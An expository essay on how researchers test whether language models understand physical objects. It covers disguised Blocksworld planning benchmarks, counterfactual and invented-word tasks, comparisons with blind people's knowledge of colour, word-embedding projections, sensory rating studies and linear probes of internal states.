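| Step | Ordinary version | Mystery version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | Feast A from B |
| 2 | Stack A on D | Overcome A from D |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | Feast B from C |
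| 4 | Put down B | Succumb B |
| 5 | Pick up C | Attack C |
| 6 | Stack C on A | Overcome C from A |

The problem comes from *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), which gives the starting position as a list of statements such as "object a craves object b". *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the substitutions. "Craves" replaces "is on top of", "planet" means an object is on the table, "province" means nothing is on top of it, "harmony" means the hand is empty, and "pain" means the hand is holding something. The rules use the same substitutions. A solver may attack an object only if there is harmony and the object has province and planet. Afterwards there is pain, and those three conditions no longer hold.

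The prompt states all of these rules, so a solver needs no other information. Someone could work out the six steps on paper without noticing that the problem is about blocks.

### From one in 600 to nearly all of them

Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues at Arizona State University have given the same 600 problems, with three to five blocks each, to successive generations of models. The table shows the share each model solved without first seeing an example.

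| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.7% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems and one of the disguised ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues added a solved example, GPT-4 solved 26 of the disguised problems. When the example also explained the reasoning at each step, it solved 54. They concluded that any planning ability GPT-4 had shown was probably due to pattern matching, because changing the names should not affect reasoning.

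Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested whether GPT-4 had failed only because it didn't realise that it was dealing with blocks. They included the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld in the prompt, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. It could translate between equivalent descriptions and solve a third of the ordinary problems, but it could rarely translate a problem and then solve it.

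A model's errors can be as informative as its scores. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a language model trained specifically to plan. It produced no valid plan for any disguised problem, and tended to answer with ordinary Blocksworld actions, which the disguised rules did not include, even when the prompt supplied the correct first step. This is strong evidence that the model relied on familiar wording.

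The large improvement came with models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview solved more than half of the disguised problems in September 2024. The figures for DeepSeek R1 come from a copy of the team's *PlanBench Static Test Set Leaderboard*. More recent models have done better. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) tested several models on 100 Mystery problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 83.7%, o4-mini 81.0% and a later version of R1 79.7%. DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, solved 10.3%. Both DeepSeek models are text-only, so training on pictures cannot explain the difference between them.

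La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report an even higher score, 97.0%, for Gemini-3-flash on 50 Mystery problems. GPT-5.4 got only 33.3% of them right, but the renaming is unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-5.4 also did badly on two sets of delivery problems with ordinary names, scoring 21.3% and 49.3%, and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged far more than GPT-5.4 across the four sets. Another language model marked each plan by comparing it with a stored solution, which could also have introduced errors.

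A harder test leaves less room for such doubts. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, first with ordinary names and then with every name replaced by a random string. A program checked each plan step by step. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, solved 245 problems with ordinary names and 231 with random strings, a drop of about 6%. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and the older GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. In 2023, GPT-4 had lost nearly all its successes on much smaller problems.

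### What a fall in score can mean

All of these models clearly do better with familiar names, and there are several possible reasons. A model may have memorised typical Blocksworld plans. It may know something about blocks, such as that pulling one from the bottom of a tower disturbs the rest, and the word "block" may prompt it to use that knowledge. Or the new names may hurt performance, because "attack" and "feast" have associations unrelated to lifting and unstacking.

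Scores vary widely between disguises, which shows that misleading names can hurt performance. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, wrote 14 more sets of names for the Mystery problems and tested QwQ-32B, a text-only reasoning model. It solved between 5% and 47% of the problems, depending on the names. It did worst with names that suggested a coherent story of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better with unrelated names. Similarly, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) found that in disguised rules for 35 games, real dictionary words caused more trouble than random strings. o1-preview showed the opposite pattern, solving 37.3% of the Blocksworld problems with random strings and 52.8% with "attack" and "feast". However, the random strings came in a more formal style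 of prompt, which may have been harder to read.

A model may also recognise a disguised problem. Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed that when the names were replaced with one set of random strings, QwQ-32B identified the problem as Blocksworld and translated it back, after which it needed far less reasoning. They suspect that some version of the Mystery test was in its training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same with Corrêa and colleagues' random strings in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved nearly as many problems as before the renaming, seven fewer in total. Recognition can't explain its success in those four, though it may have helped in the others.

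These results reveal very little about whether the models know about blocks. A traditional planning program called Fast Downward solves all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second each, using the stated rules and no other information about blocks. A language model that solves the Mystery version has likewise shown that it can plan from stated rules. A model that fails may still know what happens when a brick is placed on a paper cup.

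Even the ordinary version hardly tests knowledge of real blocks. Its blocks have no weight, and its towers never fall. Some of Corrêa and colleagues' problems contain 477 blocks, which nobody could stack in a single column on a real table. Knowing how real blocks behave would hardly raise a model's chance of success, so the likelihood ratio between the two accounts is close to 1 whether the model succeeds or fails.

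### People and disguised problems

Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on problems with ordinary names. They gave each of 50 participants one of the 600 problems, and 39 found a valid plan. Without human scores on the Mystery version, we can't tell how large a drop in performance is normal for someone who knows about blocks.

Older research suggests that the fall might be large. In 1985 the psychologists Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon studied the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. They rewrote it as stories about monsters and crystal globes, keeping exactly the same moves. Some versions took people 16 times as long as others. The comparison with Mystery Blocksworld is loose, because the stories changed more than names. Still, these people lived among solid objects and struggled with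 the less helpful stories.

Programmers have a similar problem with code that has disguised names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) sets out to compare models with people on such code, and starts from two effects already known in people. Disguised code makes them reason more slowly and deliberately, and misleading names can lead them to misread it confidently. Neither effect shows that the programmers know nothing about programming.

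### Rotated and scrambled directions

Renaming everything leaves a model with no familiar relations to work from. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried a smaller change, which kept the relations between words but made the words refer to new positions. They represented small worlds as text grids of zeros with a single 1, and labelled each grid with a direction such as "left". After seeing some examples, a model had to supply the word for a new grid.

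The rotated worlds turned the whole scheme of labels by the same angle, so opposites remained opposites. If a 1 on the left had the label "up", for example, a 1 on the right had the label "down". The scrambled worlds assigned the words to positions at random. The largest version of GPT-3 generalised to the rotated worlds, sometimes even to directions that the examples had left out, but not to the scrambled ones. The smaller models struggled with the task in general.

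The scrambled worlds serve as a control. Their labels are random, so no one could work out where "right" belongs from seeing "left" and "up", and GPT-3's poor results there don't count as a failure. If GPT-3 had succeeded in the other worlds by copying labels from similar-looking examples, it should have done about equally well in both kinds. It succeeded only where the relations between directions held, which suggests that it used what it had learned from text about those relations. The shifted colour codes that Pavlick described to Quanta Magazine use the same idea.

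A model can learn from ordinary sentences that left is the opposite of right, and this remains true after rotation. Many facts about bricks don't have such a neat structure. Whether a brick crushes a cup depends on amounts, such as the brick's weight, and rotating the word "heavy" would not test whether a model knows them.

### Keeping the words and changing the facts

Adding 27 and 62 gives 89 in ordinary arithmetic. In base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine, the same sum gives 100. Someone who has only memorised ordinary sums can get the first answer but not the second, which requires understanding how carrying works. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues built eleven pairs of tasks on this principle. They asked GPT-4 and other models to run programs that numbered the items in a list from one instead of zero, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped,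 and to write code that drew familiar objects upside down.

They also checked whether the models had understood the change. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, which requires almost no arithmetic. A model that passes this check and still gets the sum wrong has probably understood the instruction but can't apply it. This is the same precaution as asking about an empty cup before asking about the overhanging brick.

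Across the tasks, the models usually did better than chance under the altered assumptions but substantially worse than under the normal ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures specific to the familiar conditions. They acknowledged that people might also do worse if they had to answer quickly, though people could take their time and check their work. GPT-4 could only do that by writing out its steps. None of the models tested had the kind of training that later raised scores on Mystery Blocksworld, so the results are best read as a description of models in 2023.

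The design suits bricks better than Mystery Blocksworld does. An examiner could state that gravity in some room pulls towards the ceiling, and check that the model answers that a dropped coin goes up. The examiner could then describe a table bolted to the floor, with one brick lying on top and another touching its underside, and ask what happens to each brick. The brick on top should rise to the ceiling, while the one underneath stays pressed against the table. The prompt states the new direction of gravity, but the model has to supply the fact that a solid table top stops a brick. Repeating a familiar phrase like "the brick fell to the floor" would give the wrong answer for both bricks.

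However, a wrong answer would be hard to interpret, because a model might know well how bricks behave in ordinary rooms and still lose track of which way is up.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

Another side effect of renaming is that it changes how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this likelihood can affect a model's accuracy even on tasks where it logically shouldn't. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, for example, turns "brick" into "oevpx". The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

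The following year, McCoy's team repeated the analysis with o1-preview, a model trained to reason. It did much better overall and was less sensitive to the probability of the answer, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

"Overcome C from A" is an extremely improbable sentence, so part of the drop in performance on Mystery Blocksworld may have come from having to write such sentences. Tests about objects have the same problem. If the right answer is "The brick floats", a model has to produce something people rarely write, whereas "The brick sinks" is more common phrasing. Asking for "yes" or "no" reduces the difference, as long as each is correct equally often. Including some questions where the improbable answer is wrong would also help, because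 otherwise a model that has learned to expect trick questions could do well by always choosing the strange option.

Because a model's answers can depend on how probable the wording is, a test of what it knows about bricks has to hold that probability constant or measure its effect on the results. A model that does better with probable wording may still know about bricks. People on a bad telephone line also hear likely sentences more easily than unlikely ones.

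### Languages that nobody speaks

The most direct recent challenge to the word-pattern account uses invented languages. Many people now use "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, for the view that language models only recombine text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this view, that a model's behaviour comes entirely from surface patterns such as which words occur together. They described the rules of fictional languages in plain English and gave no sample output to imitate. GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3, and Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode each produced 50 responses per task.

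Zimmerman and colleagues tested models with pairs of letters that rarely occur in English. A model might write such pairs simply because they were in the prompt, so the researchers compared three conditions. In the first, they asked for an ordinary story. In the second, they listed the rare pairs but still asked for a story in English. In the third, they presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs in the output was zero in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third, so merely having the pairs in the prompt explains very little of the model's behaviour.

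In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb after each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs. This result is useful because neighbouring verbs in English are usually related, so the models had to depart from ordinary usage to comply.

The translation tasks were harder and had answer keys. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language but the future tense in the second, and two other endings also changed roles, so copying the endings would give the wrong tense. A second translation task used mainly digits and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match to the key, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and sometimes got the answer exactly right.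 GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored zero.

To check for contamination, the team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. It found only one, in unrelated contexts. The team concludes that the models can form abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions, but does not claim that they have humanlike understanding.

The evidence is more uneven than the title suggests. In the translation task with ordinary letters, every model came closer to the key than random strings did, but a model could do that by copying pieces of the prompt. The task with digits and punctuation rules this out, and only Qwen3 with reasoning did well on it. Llama 3, which the team included as a base model (one without training to follow instructions), did not reliably use rare letter pairs more often when told to write in the new language than when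 it only saw the list. Support is therefore rather weak for the claim that the strong parrot hypothesis fails even for base models.

Still, Qwen3 is text-only, and one clear success is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Counts of neighbouring words can't explain its exact translation into a language of digits it had never seen. A defender of the word-pattern account would have to allow for patterns abstract enough to let a model apply new rules to new symbols. But the results don't show whether the model knows about bricks, because the prompts supplied the rules, which were about language.

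### A dax in the bath

Mystery Blocksworld and the invented languages are both limited as tests of knowledge about objects, because the prompt contains all the facts a solver needs. An examiner could instead invent a word, state the properties of the thing it names, leave out the physics, and ask what happens. Nobody has written about the object, so the model can't rely on existing descriptions of it and has to know how objects with those properties behave.

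For their 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers told the model that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, then asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote one about an excited little sister playing tag. However, writing a fitting sentence requires only a general idea of where such a word belongs.

In 2022, Julian Eisenschlos and colleagues built a test called WinoDict from pronoun puzzles like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. They replaced the key word in each puzzle with an invented one and put its definition in the prompt. For example, a made-up adjective defined as "large in size" could replace "big" in the trophy sentence. The models of the time did far worse than on the original puzzles. Since they had been given the definition, part of their success on the originals had evidently depended on the familiar word.

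In a 2023 study, Kanishka Misra, Julia Rayz and Allyson Ettinger told language models that invented nouns belonged to familiar categories. A model should assign a higher probability to "a wug can fly" when the prompt says that a wug is a robin than when it says that a wug is a penguin. The 22 models often did this in simple cases, but many did much worse, sometimes worse than chance, when the prompt added a second invented animal as a distraction. A newer model that can keep track of a language with more than fifteen rules would probably handle two invented animals, but this is a guess.

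Neither study gives an invented word a brick's properties and asks what follows physically. Such a test would be easy to write. It could describe a dax as a rigid, waterproof block measuring 20 by 10 by 6 centimetres, with a mass of 2.4 kilograms, and ask what happens when someone lowers it into a full bath and lets go. The dax sinks, because its volume is 1,200 cubic centimetres and that much water has a mass of 1.2 kilograms. A second version could keep the mass the same but change the dimensions to 40 by 20 by 12 centimetres. This dax could displace up to 9.6 kilograms of water, so it floats with about a quarter of its volume below the surface.

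The two questions differ only in the dimensions, so a model that relies on a general association between "block" and "sinks" will get one right and one wrong. If credit requires both answers to be right, it scores zero. The prompt doesn't mention density or explain why things float. A model may have learned the principle from a physics textbook, but it still has to work out that the principle applies to something it has never read about.

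A capable model may recognise the small dax as a brick, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld disguised by random strings. The large dax is harder to identify, though it is about as dense as cork. To test whether the word matters, the examiner can ask both questions again with "brick" in place of "dax". If a model says that the large dax floats but that a brick of the same size and mass sinks, it has relied on the familiar word over the stated facts. If it gets all four answers right, the word made no difference. If it gets the large one wrong under both names, it may not know the physics or may have made an arithmetic mistake, which the examiner can check by asking for the volume.

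None of these questions requires a model to know what an actual brick weighs, because the prompt gives the weight each time. To test that knowledge, the examiner has to use the word "brick" without giving the weight. For example, the examiner could ask whether a sealed, empty ten-litre plastic canister will float in a bath with one ordinary brick strapped on top, and then ask the same about ten bricks. The canister can support somewhat less than ten kilograms, so it should float with one brick and sink with ten.

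## Comparisons with people who learned about objects from words

A text-only model can learn what a brick weighs only from words. People blind from birth learn some facts in a similar way. Colour has no feel, smell or taste, so a blind person who knows that grass is green must have learned it from others or worked it out from what they said. People still accept that a blind person can know about grass.

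*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts the philosopher John Locke's argument that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person told that marigolds are yellow could repeat the sentence and still believe that "yellow" meant the texture of the petals. This is very close to the word-pattern account, applied to a blind person instead of a model.

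*Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes Kelli, a blind four-year-old. Kelli knew that colour is a property of physical things and that only the eyes can detect it, so she could not have confused it with texture. She also knew that milk is white, grass is green and her dog was golden.

### Hippos with fur

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how blind people learn what animals look like. They tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and another 35 sighted people online. The participants ranked animals by size and height, and chose whether each one had skin, scales, feathers or fur. From groups of three animals, they picked the one whose shape differed most from the others. They also sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

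The first column of figures shows how closely the blind and sighted groups' piles agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The second is higher when sighted people described their piles in few words and used the same words as each other.

| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

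Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, even though it was the easiest property to describe. This is the opposite of what should have happened if blind people mainly remembered descriptions. Sighted people put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan together as white animals, while the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred an animal's covering from the kind of animal it is. Nearly all of them knew that pigeons have feathers, but 30% answered that elephants have fur and 50% that hippos do. These are sensible guesses for someone who knows that both are land mammals and that most land mammals have fur. Similarly, 55% answered that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, whereas 75% of the sighted group chose skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so the blind participants who reasoned from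 "fish" were closer to the truth than the sighted participants who chose skin.

Kim and colleagues call this inference from kind. A person who knows that a pigeon is a bird and that birds have feathers can infer that pigeons have feathers, even if nobody has ever said so. The method works badly for colour, because animals of the same kind come in many colours. It is also too coarse for some comparisons within a kind. Blind and sighted people agreed that giraffes are taller than lions, but only the sighted participants consistently judged them taller than elephants.

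### A dispute about white elephants

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that Kim and colleagues had been too quick to dismiss language as a source. They used static word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and have no mechanism for drawing inferences. They measured how close each animal's list was to the lists for coverings such as "skin" and "feathers", and this method assigned animals the right covering well above chance. Similarities between the animals' lists also correlated with people's judgements of shape, texture and, more weakly, colour. Lewis and colleagues added that the embeddings contained information about which animals belong to the same kind, which blind people must also learn somewhere before they can reason from it.

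In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, but said the disagreement was about how people use it. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the embeddings. The embeddings produced mistakes that no participant made, such as giving goldfish feathers. Blind participants made mistakes that fit an animal's broader kind, such as giving a hippo fur, but were no more likely than sighted participants to give a bird fur.

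In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) questioned the assumption that people mention colours that are easy to name. They searched 750 million words of subtitles for the 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one, as with "white elephant", and only 25% of all colour descriptions gave the typical colour. The same reporting bias gave text-only models trouble with the colour of bananas. A blind person who learned entirely from descriptions would therefore be expected to do badly on animal colours, which makes the comparison in the table much weaker.

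The count of colour words does not explain the furry hippos, though. Hardly anyone describes a hippo as furry, so the blind participants had probably generalised from other mammals. The same kind of evidence could help with models. A model that has memorised descriptions should do well on much-described animals and badly on obscure ones, while a model that generalises from kinds should do well on obscure but typical animals and make mistakes about exceptions. For building materials, a test could look for mistakes about exceptions such as aerated concrete blocks, which look like solid masonry but can float.

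### Why two bananas match

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, studied what people understand about why objects have the colours they do, rather than which colours they have. They asked blind and sighted adults how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Both groups expected two bananas to match, and thought two stop signs were more likely to match than two cars. A stop sign's colour helps drivers recognise it, but a car works equally well in any colour.

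The participants could have remembered hearing about bananas and stop signs, so the researchers also invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. Blind and sighted people gave the same judgements of how likely another object of the same kind was to be the same colour, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*. The blind participants could not have heard about the colours of these objects before the study, so they must have relied on a general idea of how gems and gadgets get their colours.

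Remembering a stated colour and inferring one are separate abilities. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, note that most blind people agree that school buses are yellow, which they can only have learned as a stated fact. But they cite a study in which only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, while all the sighted ones did. Someone who has never learned what colour bananas are can still infer that two bananas are probably the same colour.

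The same applies to bricks. Someone could easily have missed the stated fact that bricks are often red, but could still infer that two bricks from one pallet will probably match, because people make them by firing the same clay in the same kiln. A test of object knowledge should use questions that require this kind of inference, ideally about an invented material.

This precaution matters even more for models than for people. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, colors that many sighted people would struggle to name. GPT-3's training text has been compared to 20,000 years of human reading, so a model may have read the answer to a question that a blind person has to work out. Even if both answer correctly, they may have reached the answer in different ways.

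Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job (such as a fairy tale book or fruit candies) but not the other (such as an instruction manual or a packet of mild painkillers). Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the objects that many colours helped.

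Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. The researchers also compared how many more colours were given to one object in a pair than to the other. On this measure, GPT-4's answers correlated fairly well with the blind group's (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group's (0.23). That would make sense if GPT-4, like the blind participants, had learned about colour mainly through language. But with only 30 pairs, part of the difference could be chance.

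GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, although Hauptman and colleagues describe it as trained exclusively on text. They leave open whether it reasoned about the makers' intentions or drew on a vast memory. Its explanations don't help settle this. For example, when asked about the instruction manual, GPT-4 began with "Most I've seen", a phrase it presumably learned from the writing of people who had seen instruction manuals.

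### Learning about bricks by hand

Blind people can learn about bricks by touch as well as from words. They can pick one up and feel that it is heavy, rough and rigid. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted people acted out words in silence. The blind participants gestured less often than the sighted ones for animals and for objects that people can't handle, but there was no such difference for objects that people can handle. Bricks can be handled, so a blind person's knowledge of them isn't evidence that text could have supplied it.

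Colour is a better comparison because touch cannot help with it directly. But a blind child like Kelli still brings a lot of other experience to learning about colour. She has felt the surfaces of objects, has spent her life among people who react to things she can't detect, and can ask them questions. She is like the reader in Harnad's Chinese dictionary example who already has a first language.

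Blind people's knowledge of colour refutes the claim that a learner has to perceive a property to understand facts about it, but it can't show that a learner with no senses could do the same. Evidence for that has to come from tests on systems trained only on text. Static word embeddings are the simplest of these systems.

### A scale made from two words

Comparing two words' embeddings gives one overall measure of how similar they are, but similarity depends on which property is being compared. A dolphin is about the size of a tiger, but much wetter and less dangerous. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) shows how to read these separate properties from the same embeddings.

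For weight, the method takes the list for "heavy" and subtracts the list for "light". The result represents a direction from light to heavy. To place an object on this scale, the program multiplies its list by the direction, number by number, and adds up the products. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that "heavy" is (5, 1) and "light" is (1, 4), so the direction is (4, −3). If "brick" is (6, 2) and "sponge" is (2, 5), then

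brick: 6 × 4 + 2 × (−3) = 18

sponge: 2 × 4 + 5 × (−3) = −7

so the brick comes out as heavier. No one told the program what a brick or a sponge weighs. The ranking comes entirely from the company that the four words keep.

Grand and colleagues averaged several pairs of opposites for each scale and compared the resulting rankings with people's ratings. They ran 52 comparisons, each with 25 raters, and each combining a category, such as animals or clothing, with a property, such as size, danger, weight or wetness. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.47. The embeddings and people typically agreed on which of two items in a category ranked higher 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

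The method worked best for how masculine or feminine first names are (a correlation of 0.94) and failed for how expensive cities are (−0.15). It also needed words from both ends of the scale. Using only words like "big", or only words like "small", gave a median correlation of 0.06, probably because opposites appear in many of the same contexts and subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

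In the McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* (2022), Evelina Fedorenko, one of the researchers, describes word co-occurrence as a powerful source of learning about things one may never have perceived. That seems right, because counts of neighbouring words do contain facts about objects, such as roughly how big animals are. But it also means that a model can often answer "Which is heavier, a brick or a sponge?" using only those counts.

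The 65% figure can at least help an examiner judge how strongly a right answer supports object knowledge. If a model with object knowledge would rank 95% of pairs correctly, and word patterns alone would get 65%, each right answer favours object knowledge by 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5 to 1. The true ratio is probably lower for a large network.

### Rating thousands of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind with chatbots in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two earlier projects, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. The ratings covered eighteen properties. Seven were general, such as how pleasant, exciting or large the thing is. Six concerned how much people experience it through a particular sense, such as smell for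 a flower, and five concerned how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, each rated the same words four times with matching instructions. Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of properties for which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

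| Model | Trained on | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On every sensory and movement property, the two text-only models agreed with individual people less well than people usually agree with one another. The result is more striking because this standard is fairly low. Individual ratings are noisy, so a model that always gave the average human answer would exceed it.

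Xu and colleagues conclude that text teaches models general properties well but leaves them with a poor grasp of sensation and movement. They suggest that people may rarely write about how they move when using things, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The first explanation is plausible for bricks, since someone who writes about carrying bricks will rarely mention using both hands.

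To study the effect of images, the researchers measured how closely people's ratings of each property tracked their ratings of how much they experience the thing by sight. Ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine tracked the sight ratings closely (0.69), while taste ratings did not (0.01). GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on properties that tracked sight more closely, and how closely they tracked it explained 70% of the variation in improvement between properties. The figure was 26% when Gemini was compared with PaLM.

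Training on images could explain GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate the effects. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, and GPT-4 reduced that gap to 0.05. Pictures of food may have helped a little, but they are unlikely to account for nearly all of that improvement. Gemini, which was also trained on images, still had a gap of 5.03 on taste, only slightly smaller than PaLM's 5.46. DeepSeek's two versions of V4-Flash would allow a cleaner comparison.

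*Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) considers an easier remedy, fine-tuning a model on human ratings. It cites earlier work in which 2,000 ratings substantially improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn words. If a similarly small set of sensory ratings improved a model's answers for thousands of other words, the model had probably already learned much of the relevant information from text but was using the scale differently from people. The rating format would then have hidden some of what the model had learned, as the list format did in *The Grounding Gap*, but the improvement wouldn't show that the model had any sensory experience.

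### Whose opinion a rating measures

For the excitement scale, Xu and colleagues asked the models how arousing "human beings think each word is". A model can answer that by predicting what people say, and may do so even when the instructions don't mention people. If writers often complain about carrying bricks, a model could predict a high rating for how much people use their hands with them, without having learned what a brick weighs. A model could also know what a brick weighs and still misjudge how much people would say they experience one with their torso. Agreement with human ratings, whether high or low, is therefore limited evidence about whether a model knows facts about objects.

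Ratings also include people's mistakes. If the answer key for sharks came from the sighted participants in the animal study, a model would lose a mark for correctly answering "scales".

For many facts about bricks, an examiner can check answers against measurements instead of people's opinions. The most useful questions are those where the two disagree. One could ask which weighs more, ten ordinary bricks or the air in a bedroom three metres by four with a ceiling two and a half metres high. The air weighs more, because the room holds 30 cubic metres of it at about 1.2 kilograms each, or 36 kilograms, while ten bricks at 2.4 kilograms each weigh 24 kilograms. Most people would probably choose the bricks, so a model that only predicted popular opinion should choose them too.

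## What a model's internal states add to its answers

A model that correctly answers that the air in the bedroom outweighs ten bricks may have multiplied the volume of the room by the density of air, or it may have learned from quiz questions that the surprising option is usually right. The answer is the same either way, and Ned Block's lookup machine would give it too. The model's own explanation wouldn't settle which method it used.

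Researchers who have a model's files can record every number the network computes while producing an answer. These numbers are the model's internal states, and researchers might be able to use them to tell whether the model has learned a fact or only a way of getting the answer right. Outsiders don't have the files of models like GPT-4, so most of this research uses smaller models whose developers have released the files.

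### Reading a latitude from a network

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. In the smallest Llama-2 model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a property, such as a city's latitude, from these lists without changing the language model. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant.

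Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has only two numbers per token. It holds (4, 2) after reading "Oslo", (2, 1.5) after "Rome" and (1, 0.5) after "Cairo". The cities lie at about 60, 42 and 30 degrees north, and a probe with weights of 8 and 4 and a constant of 20 gets all three right:

Oslo: 4 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 20 = 60

Rome: 2 × 8 + 1.5 × 4 + 20 = 42

Cairo: 1 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 20 = 30

A probe with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three cities, so fitting these three proves nothing yet. The probe has to be tested on a city that was not used to fit it. If the layer holds (2, 0.75) after "Athens", the probe predicts a latitude of 39 degrees, and the true figure is 38. A probe can reliably come this close for new cities only if the model's numbers carry information about where those cities are.

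Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran 39,585 place names and the names of 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2, a family of text-only models. They saved the internal states at the last token of each name, trained probes on some of the names and tested them on the rest. They scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who gives the average for every place:

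R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If three places lie at 10, 30 and 50 degrees, always predicting their average, 30, gives squared errors of 400, 0 and 400, or 800 in total. A probe that predicts 14, 30 and 46 has squared errors totaling 32, so its R² is 1 − 32/800 = 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than always predicting the average scores below zero.

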